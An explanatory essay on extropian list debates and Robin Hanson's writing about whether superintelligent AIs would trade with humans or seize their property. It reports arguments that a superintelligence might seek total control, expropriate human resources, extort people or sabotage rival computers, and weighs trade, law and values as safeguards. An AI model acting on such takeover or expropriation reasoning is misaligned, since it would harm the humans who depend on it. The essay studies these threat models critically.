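# Trade, comparative advantage and property rights as early arguments that superhuman AIs would not harm humans

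## The extropian debate and the economics it borrowed

During the 1990s, a group of futurists who called themselves extropians argued, mostly by e-mail, about what would happen to people once machines became far more capable than any human. Some drew on economics to argue that such a superintelligence would still gain by trading with people and obeying the property laws that govern trade. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote for the extropians' magazine, eventually based his own case more on law than on trade. Other extropians replied that machines could put human resources to better use themselves, or would need no partners, or would leave people too weak to bargain. Writers on AI have since restated both sides.

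### The extropians and their list

The extropian circle began with the magazine *Extropy*, which Max More and Tom W. Bell launched in 1988 as graduate students at the University of Southern California. More was an English philosopher who had changed his name from Max O'Connor, and Bell wrote as T. O. Morrow. The first issue ran to 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000). They meant "extropy", the opposite of entropy, as a measure of intelligence, order and capacity for growth. Their readers hoped to lengthen their lives, settle space and perhaps become uploads, which are working computer copies of particular human brains. Uploads can themselves be copied, which matters a good deal for the economics.

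The e-mail list followed in 1991. Perry Metzger founded it, according to *Diminishing degrees of separation*, a later post to the list. In *The Tomorrow People*, a profile for the British newspaper the *Observer*, McClellan (1995) counted about 360 paid-up members of More's Extropy Institute and another 500 people on the list, which he described as the group's real meeting place.

Most members distrusted government. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) advertised the magazine partly as a place to learn how markets and voluntary associations could take over the state's useful functions. The sociologist James Hughes, a critic who wanted a more democratic movement, traced this outlook to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) also reported a poll of list participants from early that year in which 56 percent called themselves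 libertarian or anarchist. The share may have been higher during the arguments about trade, since Hughes noticed more non-libertarians arriving in the late 1990s.

A libertarian on the list could doubt that people would do well among superior machines, so the claim that markets would keep people safe needed its own argument. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Goertzel calls an extropian hero, told the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket" and that this hardly mattered.

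### Order without a planner

"Order Without Orderers" (More, 1991), published in the magazine *Extropy*, distinguished two kinds of order. People design constructed orders, such as a car, a computer program or the legal structure of a company. Spontaneous orders arise without a designer when many separate elements follow the same rules, as with crystals, languages, living species and free markets.

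His case for markets follows Hayek's argument about knowledge. Billions of people each know things about their own work and wants that nobody else knows, and they could not put much of it into words. A central planner would need all of it, but some people would refuse to tell, others would be unable to, and whatever the planner did collect would be out of date by the time it arrived. Prices avoid this problem because a baker's price already reflects what she knows about baking, and her customers need to know only the price. In a list post five years later, *Re: The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) repeated that planned orders have their place and that unplanned ones matter most for whole economies and societies.

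He added that planners would fail at the task however powerful their data processing. If he was right, a superintelligence would fail at it too, and so would have its own reasons to use prices and leave other producers alone. He also described "agoric" software, a proposal by the computer scientist Mark Miller and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler in which programs own their data and bid against one another for memory and disk space. Extropians were therefore used to thinking of machines as owners and buyers some years before they argued about whether machines would buy from people.

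In More's account, a market needs rules in the form of private property rights, beginning with each person's ownership of herself. He left open whether enforcing them requires a state. *Privately Produced Law* (Bell, 1991), in the same issue, discussed law made without one. More warned that a market can absorb a fair amount of theft and coercion but falls into disorder when they become too common. His warning describes what an economy loses when people ignore property rights, but it gives someone who could ignore them safely much less reason to hold back.

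The essay comes closest to such a reason with Tit-for-Tat, the strategy that did best in a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. A player using it cooperates first, retaliates when the other side cheats, and then forgives. But any program in that tournament could hurt any other, and a human who cannot hurt a superintelligence cannot play Tit-for-Tat against it. More (1996) still kept the general hope in *The Extropian Principles*, which made spontaneous order the fifth of the movement's five principles and cited game theory on the benefits of cooperation.

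### The main texts, 1990 to 2009

Hanson made his first contribution outside the list. On the last day of 1990, while working at a NASA research center, he posted *Down and Out in Nanoland* (Hanson, 1990) to sci.nanotech, an internet discussion group on nanotechnology. He argued that uploads could copy themselves faster than total wealth could grow, so most minds might end up near the edge of poverty. He developed the argument at length for *Extropy* in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), concluding that wages would fall while total wealth rose. The magazine also printed his e-mail debate with Drexler that year. According to the summary in Hanson's own list of his non-academic publications, he doubted that nanotechnology would arrive as suddenly as Drexler feared, and he was wary of solving politics by building robots to rule everyone. His more formal 1998 paper, *Economic Growth Given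 Machine Intelligence*, modeled how machines first raise human wages and can later push them down.

The list discussed trade directly in the summer of 1999. A member called den Otter expected any superintelligence to seek total control. More (1999) replied on 28 July, in *Re: IA vs. AI*, that uploaded humans would be additional trading partners. Den Otter (1999) answered on 1 August that, past a certain level of power, the drawbacks of having competitors outweigh the benefits. Two weeks later Julian Assange, who went on to found WikiLeaks, predicted on the list that superintelligences would grind humanity up for "spare atoms", and the Swedish computer scientist Anders Sandberg asked him about the law of comparative advantage. Sandberg (1999) then applied the law to superintelligences in *SI Comparative Advantage*.

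Ten years later, Hanson shifted his emphasis from trade to law. In his blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) argued that people should care less about what future robots want than about whether robots and humans share a law that keeps the peace.

### Comparative advantage, with one example

Sandberg's question puzzled some readers of the list. One asked what the law was, and the answers varied in quality. Bradbury (1999), in *SI Comparative Advantage*, described comparative advantage as being better placed than others to make something, and gave the example of shoe factories moving to wherever labor is cheapest. That is close to absolute advantage, which means making more of a good than another producer can from the same inputs. By that definition, a human who is worse than a machine at everything has nothing to sell.

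A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if making one more unit of it means giving up less of other goods than another producer would. David Ricardo made the idea famous in 1817 with English cloth and Portuguese wine. J. R. Molloy gave the list a correct version, in which a country that is half as productive as its neighbor in one good and a quarter as productive in another should make the first and buy the second. Daniel Ust, who posted as Technotranscendence, didn't know the phrase but recognized the idea as what the economist Ludwig von Mises called the law of association. In *Re: Free Will*, Technotranscendence (1999) described a lawyer who types twice as fast as her secretary, earns $200 an hour at law and pays $12 an hour for typing. An hour of typing would save her two hours of the secretary's wages, or $24, but cost her $200 in fees.

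The same reasoning can be put in terms of an AI and a person. Suppose that in an hour the AI can make 100 designs or 50 meals, while the person can make 1 design or 2 meals. The AI has the absolute advantage in both. But it gives up 2 designs for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only half a design, so she has the comparative advantage in meals.

Suppose the AI can use 2 meals and the person wants designs. If each produces alone, which economists call autarky, the AI cooks for 2.4 minutes and designs for the rest of the hour, while the person spends her hour on a single design. If they trade at a rate of 1 design per meal, she cooks 2 meals and trades both to the AI, which designs for the full hour and gives her 2 of its 100 designs.

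| After one hour | Each alone | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 96 designs, 2 meals | 98 designs, 2 meals |
| Person | 1 design | 2 designs |
| Both together | 97 designs, 2 meals | 100 designs, 2 meals |

Trade leaves the AI with 2 more designs than it could have had alone, and the person with 1 more. These extra designs are the gains from trade. Any price between half a design and 2 designs per meal leaves both better off. Below half a design, the person would do better to make her own designs, and above 2, the AI would do better to cook.

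The person has doubled her income, while the AI has gained about 2 percent. Even at the lowest price she could accept, it would gain only 3 designs from an hour of her cooking. This gain doesn't grow as the AI improves. If the AI became a thousand times faster at both tasks, it would still give up 2 designs to make a meal, and buying two meals from her would still save it 2 designs. Its output would then be 100,000 designs, so the saving would be 0.002 percent of the total.

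In the hour, the first AI saves 72 seconds by trading, and the faster one saves less than a tenth of a second. If ordering and checking the food took longer than the time saved, the AI would do better to cook for itself. A million cooks would save the faster AI a million times as much, if it could use two million meals.

### What a property right adds

In all of this, the person owns her time, kitchen and ingredients, and the AI owns its computers. Ricardo also took ownership for granted. He compared trade with no trade, and his example leaves out the possibility that England might seize Portugal's vineyards.

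A property right is an enforced claim to use, keep and sell a thing. The AI can cook its own meals or buy the person's, but if nobody enforces her rights, it can also expropriate her property, which means taking it without consent or payment. Suppose the electricity and floor space of her kitchen would let the AI do six more minutes of work every hour. It would make 10 extra designs in that time, compared with the 2 it gains by buying meals. The AI therefore gains by seizing the kitchen unless it would lose more than 8 designs an hour through fighting, punishment or partners who no longer trust it. Enforcement has to make the loss that large, because the gains from trade are too small to deter the seizure.

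Yudkowsky (1999) raised this point on the list in *Re: SI Comparative Advantage*, objecting in a single sentence that the theorem fails when the worst producers hold resources that the best producers could use better.

### Three questions that the debate ran together

Much of the talking past one another in 1999 came from treating three questions as one:

1. Would machines gain from trading with people?
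2. Would they refrain from taking what people own?
3. Would the terms of trade let people live?

According to the theory of comparative advantage, machines would gain from trading with people if they wanted something people can make and if dealing with people used fewer resources than it saved. More was talking about this kind of gain when he told den Otter that uploads would be partners for exchange, but den Otter was worried about control, and so about uploads taking what they wanted instead of trading for it.

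Machines could gain from trading with people and still gain more by taking their property. To judge whether they would take it, the essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI* compares the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, with what its human owner might produce with it. Machines might also leave people's property alone even if they had no use for human work. Hanson's 2009 post describes such a case, in which humans live on the income from what they own, like retirees in a foreign country with few skills to offer.

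Whether people could live on the terms depends on the price, and the theory gives only a range for it. Where the price falls in that range depends on each party's bargaining power, which depends on what the party can withhold and on its outside option, meaning what it gets if there is no deal. If the talks in the example break down, the person gets 1 design instead of 2 and the AI gets 96 instead of 98, so she needs the deal far more than it does.

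Even a trade that benefits her may not pay enough to live on. The subsistence wage is the lowest pay on which a worker, human or machine, can keep going. If rent, power and food cost her 3 designs an hour, she cannot live on the 2 she earns, even though trade has doubled her income and nobody has robbed her. Hanson's papers of 1990 and 1994 concern a market where contracts are enforced and copied workers drive wages down to subsistence. He thought that people who already had wealth when this happened could go on living well on it, as long as they kept their property.

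## The case from trade: even a weaker producer is worth dealing with

More and den Otter argued in a thread about whether AI or enhanced humans should come first. In a post of 24 July 1999, den Otter called it close to suicidal to build an AI and hope for its goodwill. He expected the worst of any mind that became superintelligent alone, so he wanted everyone working on uploading to upload at the same moment instead. He thought people would seem as slow and predictable as ants to such a mind. In his view, evolution had given humans altruism and honor because they are too weak to manage without one another, and a superintelligence could drop those feelings. It would then see other minds as competitors for resources and try to control everything.

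More replied on 28 July that by the same reasoning adults should keep children ignorant, since educated children grow up to compete with them. He thought den Otter was assuming a zero-sum world, in which one party can gain only what another loses. Most of Africa was poorer and less educated than Europe and the Americas, and More thought that its catching up would add hugely to the world's ideas, goods and services. He thought humans who became uploads would add to output in the same way. He said he wouldn't want total control even for himself. He also said that den Otter's conclusion might follow for an omnipotent being, but that omnipotence was a fantasy.

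The comparison with Africa supports less than More wanted it to. It gives a superintelligence a reason to welcome more capable partners, such as uploads, but has little bearing on people who stay as they are. It also concerns things that people produce, whereas den Otter was worried about matter and energy. A superintelligence could agree that trade raises output and still want a larger share of the raw materials.

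Den Otter answered on 1 August by working out what a peer would be worth to a superintelligence:

1. A superintelligence can expand and redesign its own mind. If it gets stuck on a problem, it can build more computing modules or try new ways of thinking, so it needs nobody's help.
2. It is practically immortal and has no need to hurry. Even if the universe will end one day, it has billions of years to find a solution.
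3. It won't be lonely, because it can remove its wish for company or create another mind.
4. A peer is therefore worth 0 to it.
5. But a peer might have goals that include destroying it, and would use up resources that it could need for its own growth. That brings the value down to, say, −1.
6. Rational minds look for positive values, so it will try to limit the number of potential competitors.

He added that this held for any very powerful mind, so More's point about omnipotence made no difference. He said cooperation was for "the weak and limited".

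Den Otter described what a superintelligence could do for itself, but not what it would give up by doing so. A computing module takes matter, energy and design work that could have gone into something else. If a partner will supply the module in exchange for less than that, buying it is better, however good the superintelligence is at building modules. His best answer is that a superintelligence has no need to hurry, since a mind with endless patience loses little by doing every job itself in turn. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence would need no peers, but called it a coin flip whether such minds would feel any urgency. A list member writing as jmcasey, whom Bradbury quoted later that month, assumed they would, and that a mind living in nanoseconds might want to avoid spending even a millisecond making something.

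A trading partner can save resources as well as time. Den Otter thought a peer would do harm by using resources, which can be true only if resources are scarce. But if they are scarce, a partner who saves some of them has some value. He may still have been right that the danger from a peer, together with the resources it uses, outweighs what it saves. To show that, he needed to estimate the saving, but he treated it as zero.

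The two had discussed some of this a year earlier. In *Re: 5,000,000,000 transhumans?*, More (1998) said that specialization and the division of labor would still apply to superintelligences. He pointed out that oil companies build hospitals in central Africa, though they might seem to have no need to benefit poor people. Den Otter (1998), replying under the same title, attributed the hospitals to public relations, which matter to companies because none is powerful enough to do whatever it wants. He accepted the division of labor but expected a superintelligence to divide the work among its own parts. He thought outsiders could offer it entertainment and extra computing power, but that neither was worth the risk of an attack. Even so, he gave roughly a one in three chance that some superintelligences would help people upgrade.

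Phil Osborn gave a different reason for wanting company in *Re: IA vs. AI* (1999). He argued that a conscious mind stays sane only through constant feedback from the real world, and that it gets a true picture of itself only from a relationship with another conscious mind. By this argument, an isolated superintelligence would have to devote a lot of resources to staying sane. Osborn admitted that designers could remove this need, though he doubted that what remained would be conscious. His argument is a guess about the psychology of minds that nobody had built. It would also be a stronger reason to seek companions near the superintelligence's own level, since Osborn thought the most unusual minds have the most trouble finding a soul mate.

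Den Otter's plan depended on peers tolerating one another. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted, he predicted that people who uploaded together would more likely compromise than fight for supremacy. The kinder ones might protect ordinary humans, because the others wouldn't risk a lethal conflict over it. When Yudkowsky pressed him, den Otter conceded that sooner or later it would be "every upload for himself". On this view, uploads leave each other alone because a fight would be dangerous, whether or not they trade. More's view was close to this. He granted that some superintelligences might want to wipe people out and agreed that it made sense to deal with them from a position of strength.

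### The law of comparative advantage on the list

Sandberg had begun to make the economic case that spring, when Raymond Van De Walker asked the list how to prevent a war of extermination between humans and transhumans, meaning people whom technology has taken beyond present human limits. In *Re: Interspecific War*, Sandberg (1999) answered "Rationality", arguing that getting rid of another species is costly and dangerous, and that both species could gain from trade instead. Sandberg made this conditional on irrational agents being few or weak, and on no technology giving its owners total dominance over everyone else. The second condition is a large concession, since den Otter thought a superintelligence would have exactly that kind of dominance.

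After asking Assange his question in August, Sandberg let others explain comparative advantage, saying that he wasn't yet good at economics. He concluded from their answers that it makes economic sense to have even "lesser" creatures in the system.

One of those answers, from Molloy, already covered a country that was worse than its neighbor at everything. Chris Hibbert went further when he corrected Bradbury, who had described comparative advantage as a matter of who is best placed to make what. In *Re: SI Comparative Advantage*, Hibbert (1999) said the surprising part is that a country with the advantage in every market still benefits when the others produce whatever they are least bad at. If the worst producers stopped, he wrote, all traders would be "strictly worse off". He thought the implications for superintelligence should be obvious. Bradbury accepted the correction the same day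 but doubted that superintelligences light-years apart would find trade worth the delay.

Hibbert's claim is a little too strong when there are more than two traders. Technotranscendence mentioned a socialist acquaintance, Deedra Merope, who said that nobody had proved the law of comparative advantage for more than two parties. Technotranscendence suggested that any market breaks down into pairs. He buys bread from a baker, who bought grain from a farmer, who leases land from a bank. This shows that each deal leaves both parties better off than they would be without it, but a newcomer can change which deals are available.

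In the earlier example, the cook earned 2 designs by selling the AI 2 meals. Suppose a second machine arrives that can make 10 designs or 100 meals in an hour, and offers meals at a fifth of a design each. The AI will buy from the machine. The cook gives up half a design for every meal she makes, so she can't match the price, and she goes back to making 1 design for herself. She is no worse off than she would have been alone, but she has lost her gains from trade.

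While she is in the market, the second machine can't charge the AI more than half a design per meal, because above that price she would start cooking again. Without her, it could charge almost two. Contrary to Hibbert, then, her competitors gain if she leaves the market altogether, while her customer loses. The law of comparative advantage implies only that trade won't leave her worse off than she would be without it, as long as she keeps her kitchen.

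The essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* restates the case for trade in units of energy. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for the hamburger and 20 for the video. If the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, she uses 10,000 joules to get them instead of 20,000, and the AI uses 10 joules to get the video instead of 20. Both gain, even though the AI is 2,000 times as efficient as she is at making hamburgers and 500 times as efficient at making videos.

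People's bodies take up atoms and energy that a superintelligence could use for something else. Lee Daniel Crocker thought people could "earn our keep" by producing something it valued slightly more than those atoms, even if it could make the same thing itself. He thought art, or merely entertaining behavior, might be enough. Yudkowsky quoted this argument before rejecting it.

Crocker's condition is much harder to meet than Ricardo's. The person who makes the cat video meets Ricardo's because she saves the AI 10 joules, but she fails Crocker's because the AI could make 500 videos with the energy she puts into one. Ricardo's theory doesn't count that energy as a loss to the AI, since it belongs to her. Crocker's condition matters only where a superintelligence could take that energy.

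Trade also requires the two sides to have different relative costs. If the AI in the earlier example could make 100 designs or 200 meals, it would be a hundred times better than the cook at both. Each would then give up half a design per meal, so no price could benefit them both. Bradbury had listed mostly material sources of difference, such as the size of a superintelligence's star. In a second post of 17 August, Sandberg added differences in mental architecture, personality and skills. Following Moravec, he thought that minds might sell each other heuristics, which are rules of thumb for problems too messy to solve exactly. He was writing about trade among superintelligences. Human brains also differ from machines, but people would have something to sell only if that difference gave them a lower relative cost in something machines wanted.

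### Whether the weaker producers would last

Before the end of his post, Hibbert began to suspect that the analysis belonged to "old-fashioned static economics". If populations change and evolve, competition may eliminate the worst producers over the long term, particularly if they inherit what makes them worst. His example, followed by a smiley, was being biological. He still thought that at any moment every producer should look for its greatest comparative advantage and compete there.

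People can gain from trade while their population shrinks. The theory of comparative advantage takes the producers as given and identifies what each should make. It doesn't predict whether they will earn enough to raise the next generation. If a population could support only 98 children for every 100 parents, its numbers would halve in about 35 generations, even if its members gained from every trade they made.

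Van De Walker (1999) had already made a case of this kind from ecology in *Re: Inadvertent media malevolence*, quoting a 1987 textbook by Paul Ehrlich and Jonathan Roughgarden on how similar two species can be if both are to survive in the same place. The limit depends on the ratio of their carrying capacities, meaning the population of each that the environment can support. Species with nearly equal capacities can live in nearly the same way, but a species with a far lower capacity survives only by living quite differently from the stronger one. The textbook's examples were lake fish and Caribbean lizards. Van De Walker concluded that, without other effects, ordinary humans were certain to die out and therefore had a strong incentive to exterminate transhumans early.

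Sandberg had argued, in a passage Van De Walker quoted, that such models don't fit humans, because people adapt niches to their own use and have many goals besides having as many offspring as possible. He added that comparative advantage might give the two species a strong incentive to specialize. Van De Walker answered that atoms and energy eventually set a limit, however cleverly anyone uses them. He also said that most species ignore each other's territory, and he expected transhumans to ignore human property as humans ignore the territories of dogs and cats.

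The ecological models leave out trade, so they can't show that what happened to the lizards would happen to populations that trade. Both the models and the economics suggest that a weaker party does better when it differs from the stronger one. Sandberg would find it harder to use comparative advantage to answer Van De Walker's remark about territory, because the theory assumes that each side keeps what it owns. If people did keep their property, the question left from Hibbert's doubt would be whether their income covered the cost of living once machines had multiplied.

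### A chain of trading partners

Sandberg's second argument doesn't depend on Ricardo. In his first post of 17 August, he said he was no fan of the "instant god" scenario, in which the first AI or upload improves itself so quickly that it alone can decide everybody's future. He thought it much more likely that minds would improve continuously and pay others to do much of the work. He imagined a mind too busy designing its new cognitive core to write its own user interface, so it would hire someone else and pay with its old core. Minds would specialize, and eventually there would be a long tail of traders at different levels of ability, with the superintelligences at the far end.

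In this picture, the most powerful mind buys from minds slightly less capable than itself, they buy from less capable minds in turn, and people sell to buyers not far above them. The most powerful mind therefore doesn't have to gain anything from dealing with humans directly. Payment in old cores would help keep the chain together by making the sellers more capable. Sandberg thought this made it less likely that anyone would eat people, because a mind that wanted to would have competitors and partners nearly as strong as itself, and because even the "ants" would have economic ties to the rest.

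Those ties may not reach far, though. Suppose each level buys a tenth of what it uses from the level below. The top level then relies on the second level down for a hundredth of its supplies, and on the sixth level down for a millionth. If people are six levels down, the top minds would barely notice losing them. The buyers just above people would lose a tenth of their supplies, which gives them a reason to object, but they are the weakest of the machines. They could protect people only if they were strong enough to do it themselves or got help from minds higher up.

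Sandberg also had to assume that progress would be gradual. More had made the same assumption in 1998, when he told den Otter that den Otter's view depended on superintelligence arriving all at once and leaving everyone else far behind. Den Otter replied that a lead of hours, minutes or even seconds could be decisive, because the first superintelligence could sabotage most of the world's computers and pull ahead in the confusion. He put the chance that superintelligence would stay with a small group or a single mind at 50 percent or more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in the 1998 collection *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, thought that people could use economic reasoning to predict some of what superintelligences would do if there were several independent competitors, but he too suspected that there might not be.

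Gradual progress might not be enough either. If machines improve a little every year and people don't, the minds just above human level will move further ahead, and unless others replace them, people will have no machines near their own level to trade with. Sandberg's old cores could serve as replacements if somebody kept them running, but their owners would scrap them if the electricity and space were more useful for newer machines.

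In August 1996, three years before the thread on comparative advantage, More wrote that people would have a strong position if superintelligences needed them for physical work. But he also thought that superintelligences in the computer networks could extort a great deal if they were so inclined, so he wanted their designers to pay attention to the values they built in. Sandberg, who quoted More's message in *Re: Thinking about the future...*, agreed about the values but thought they might be hard to code. He added that any superintelligence could work out that humans react irrationally to extortion. The strong position More described would last until the machines had robots to do the physical work.

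## The case from law: machines would keep property rules for their own sake

The arguments from trade apply only while people can do something that a machine will pay for. Hanson thought property law could protect people long after anyone wanted their work, because machines would want property rules for their dealings with one another, and people could keep their homes and savings under the same rules.

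### Short people and tall people

Hanson first made the argument near the end of his 1994 article on uploads. In his scenario, uploads borrow the money for their brains and bodies and repay it out of their wages. Everyone else can grow rich as lenders and shareholders even as their own wages fall. This works only if uploads honor their debts, so he asked what would happen if they took over by force, refused to repay and seized other kinds of capital.

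He answered with a comparison to short people, who could kill all the tall people tonight. Most societies contain many other groups that could take over if their members acted together, but this rarely happens. Short people know that blond people might be killed next week, and that nobody can tell where the killing would end. They also have tall friends. Violence is more common, he wrote, between groups that live apart, such as neighboring nations, or that a society sharply segregates, such as slaves.

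He therefore advised integrating uploads as fully as possible, so that they would live and work among ordinary people and borrow and sell through the same institutions. He thought it unwise to banish them to space, the seas or the attic, to tax them especially heavily, or to own them as people own software or dogs. In a footnote he applied similar reasoning to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

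Lenders could also protect themselves, if the law let them, by refusing loans to every copy of a person once one copy had purposely defaulted. Copies of the same person would then have a reason to police one another, at least while they still wanted to borrow.

Uploads might be less like short people than Hanson suggested. In the same article, he thought billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job, and that some families of copies might be very loyal. A few dozen loyal clans could plot together more easily than millions of short people. But each clan would also be easy to single out, so each would have reason to fear being the next target after the humans.

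### Choosing a country to retire in

Fifteen years later, Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want. Most wanted weak ones that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. When he asked what should happen if he became a robot himself, they said he should lose all his human privileges. Two dozen experts at a workshop around the same time were mostly willing to accept powerful robots, but thought it very important to give them the right values.

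In his 2009 post on law and values, Hanson argued that both groups had missed the main point. People who had to leave their country would look for a nation with people they liked, cheap goods, buyers for their skills, and protection from theft and violence. They wouldn't look for one whose people were short and sickly, or choose one by its answers to the World Values Survey. Someone retiring abroad could worry less about selling their skills but would still want the rest.

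He applied this to two eras. In the early to intermediate era, when robots aren't vastly more capable than people, he thought people should want them to be as able as possible, because able robots make productive partners. In the later era, when people have little to offer and live on what they own, they need robots that obey the law well enough to respect property. If the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they used with people, Hanson thought people could afford "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich universe.

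The argument depends mostly on the same law covering human and machine property. Suppose two robot firms settle who owns a power station in the same court, under the same rules, that protect a retired teacher's house. A robot that wants the house has to persuade the court to make an exception, and the owners of the power station may wonder what other exceptions the court will make. If human property came under a separate code, the robots could repeal that code without affecting their own property rights.

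Retirees living abroad have more protection than humans would have in Hanson's later era. Many receive their pensions from home, so a host country that drove them out would lose their spending, and their own governments might object. In Hanson's later era, people would hold their wealth inside the robots' economy and have no other country to ask for help.

Commenters on the post repeatedly raised the possibility that robots would exterminate people. Hanson replied the next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, by quoting his 1994 passage about short and tall people. The column *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?* (Skenazy, 2016) reports a simpler version of the argument from a public debate in New York, that people don't kill retirees for having stopped work. But workers expect to be old one day and want the same treatment, and robots would have no such reason to spare humans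 because they don't expect to become human.

The post also left open how robots would come to share a law with people. Daniel Filan sketched one way on his podcast AXRP, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). In his scenario, AIs are smarter than people in some ways and dumber in others for a few decades, so they have to work with people and become part of the human property system. By about 2100 AIs do almost all the work, and people live on the proceeds of land and companies. The law of Hanson's later era would then be carried over from the earlier one. If the transition took only months, machines would have signed few contracts under human law and would lose little by abandoning it.

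### Whether law matters more than values

Hanson thought people shouldn't much care what robots want, provided the robots get it by trading. He allowed for some small effects. Robots that like hiking would crowd the trails, and robots that share a person's taste in food would bring more of that food to the neighborhood. He also allowed that newcomers with votes could overturn the law and that very unhappy ones might revolt, both of which would be larger effects. One reader asked why designers who could make robots value obedience to the law would not give them other values as well.

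Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, thought Hanson was right about one sense of "shared values". If two people each value their own pleasure, they share a value, but neither does anything for the other. In another sense, an AI would share people's values if it wanted them to get what they want. Grace compared the gains from trading with the world economy to the gains from having a world economy that wished above all to please you. In the earlier example, the cook earned 2 designs an hour by trading with the AI, but an AI that cared about her could have given her most of the 100 it made.

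Even so, Grace expected laws to get far more attention than values, and thought they should, because people can check whether an AI obeys laws. Nobody can predict in detail what a more intelligent mind will do, so outsiders can't easily work out its values from its behavior, but they have a better chance of telling whether it has broken a simple rule. People already deal with companies this way. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but has almost no way to find out whether its toilet break policy is the best one by everybody's values.

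A programmer might do best by giving an AI all of human values, but everyone else would have to trust that the programmer had done so. But Grace thought values may matter most if an AI becomes so powerful, so quickly, that only its programmer has any say.

### Property rules inside computers

Hanson's condition assumes that machines would have property law among themselves. Miller and Drexler's earlier papers on agoric software gave reasons to expect something like it. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) starts from a programming problem. As programs grew, one part would change data that another part relied on, and the whole program would fail in unexpected ways. Programmers responded with encapsulation, which prevents one piece of software from reading or altering the inside of another. Miller and Drexler pointed out that property rights similarly stop people from interfering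 with what others own, which lets owners plan better.

They wanted pieces of software, which they called objects, to own and trade processor time, memory and data. A new object with no reputation could leave a cash bond with a third party and lose it if its work was bad. Objects could also hire people for problems that needed human knowledge.

Miller and Drexler's companion paper, *Comparative Ecology* (1988), compares such a market with a biological ecosystem. A predator gains less than its prey loses, and over time both put more resources into what Miller and Drexler call "teeth and armor". Trees also waste resources by growing huge trunks only to reach the light before their neighbors do. Where nobody can seize goods, anyone who wants them has to offer something in return. In a computer, designers can make the rule against theft as firm as a law of physics. Miller and Drexler didn't think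 this would get rid of fraud, because a system would have to understand every promise to detect every broken one.

These papers support the first half of Hanson's argument. Machines with different owners and different knowledge would have good reasons to keep property rules among themselves, however able each of them was. But encapsulation weakens the second half, that robbing people would set a dangerous precedent. The precedent is dangerous only if machines depend on one another's restraint to keep their own property. If encapsulation makes theft between machines impossible, they can take the teacher's house without risking their own property. They would still depend on restraint to protect things like power stations, which software can't encapsulate.

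The stronger protection could also cover whatever people held inside the system, such as an account balance. This is close to what Miller and Drexler had in mind, since they expected computer markets to join up with human ones. They also warned that software running beneath the layer that enforces the rules can ignore those rules and "wreak havoc" on everything above. Machines that controlled the hardware could do the same.

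### Foreigners and later generations

The philosopher David Chalmers worried that if an AI valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, people couldn't expect to survive in the long run. Hanson replied in *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010) that people fear robots for the same reasons they fear foreigners. They instinctively distrust strangers because they once could keep the peace only with people like themselves, but trade, contracts and treaties now keep the peace between very different people. They also fear that richer outsiders will outbid them for scarce things such as sea views. Different values reduce this competition, since a robot that prefers mountains won't bid for sea views. They fear war and theft too. Hanson took this fear seriously, but thought that nations prevent war and theft by making commitments and monitoring each other, and that sympathy plays little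 part.

He noted that most horses could not earn their keep once cars replaced them. He thought people could do better because interest rates had long been high and typical wages were far above subsistence, so modest savings could support many descendants if property rights stayed secure. Horses had no savings, and no law treated them as owners. His argument that people could survive being outbid by machines therefore depends on his argument that machines would not steal from them.

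When readers took Hanson to mean that robots were harmless, he added a note saying that they weren't and that people should worry about things other than values. He wanted people and robots to live intermingled, so that many natural alliances would include both. He also wanted the same institutions to keep the peace within each group and between the two.

Hanson turned this into a proposal in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), which treats superintelligences as a younger generation. In market economies, people save while they are strong and rely on others to honor promises to them when they are weak. Strangers in rich countries usually keep those promises, although crime, fraud, taxes and hyperinflation reduce what the old receive. Hanson wanted strong enforcement of retirement contracts, and also of bequests that pay later generations to keep up older loyalties. Courts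 now enforce few such bequests, out of a distaste for control by "dead hands". Once enforcement was deeply entrenched, he expected our descendants to hesitate to break it for fear of undermining contracts in general. He thought this far easier and safer than Chalmers's ideal of proving that an AI, and every AI it builds, will always have benign values.

In *The Singularity: A Reply to Commentators*, Chalmers (2012) saw two problems with Hanson's plan, both due to the gap in power between humans and AIs. People might have less to offer an AI than it could gain in other ways, and the AI might have little reason to respect human law. He thought both problems depended greatly on what the AI valued, so Hanson's plan would also need AIs with suitable values.

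Hanson answered in *When Is “Soon”?* that a gap this large makes sense only if a single machine gets far ahead of everyone else. If civilization as a whole speeds up instead, so that the next 300 years bring as much change as the last 100,000, each generation would still overlap with one of roughly comparable power. Distant generations have always differed enormously in power and had little reason to respect one another's wishes, yet conflict between them stayed manageable because neighboring generations were close to equal.

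This resembles Sandberg's chain of trading partners, with generations in place of levels of ability, and it has a similar weakness. In the past, people died before their distant descendants arrived, but someone who lives on savings while machines pass through hundreds of generations has to deal with the distant generations too. Hanson's post includes a thought experiment in which each generation preserves a few brains in plastic, and later generations revive them over a very long time. He doubted that this would make conflict between generations unmanageable, and he was probably right about the generations doing the reviving. But the revived people would depend entirely on what strangers chose to do with them, and Chalmers was worried about people in that position.

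### The argument in steps

Grace tried to work out why law might hold, since Hanson hadn't offered much explanation. She had doubted that it would protect people from AI far more powerful than they were, and partly changed her mind. Comparing the value of someone's property with what she might produce, Grace thought, covers only one powerful AI dealing with one person. Her argument about many of each goes roughly as follows:

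1. No single agent is more powerful than all the others combined.
2. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Conflict is costly, so agents as a whole would do better without it.
3. Law prevents this when a large majority, measured by power, commits itself to side with whoever is under attack.
4. The majority will punish anyone who deserts it, unless most of its members desert together. That is hard to arrange in secret, because anyone whom the plotters approach can report them.
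5. Even if a majority did rob a minority, the winners would then belong to a smaller group with a precedent for robbing minorities. Many of them would have a significant chance of being next.
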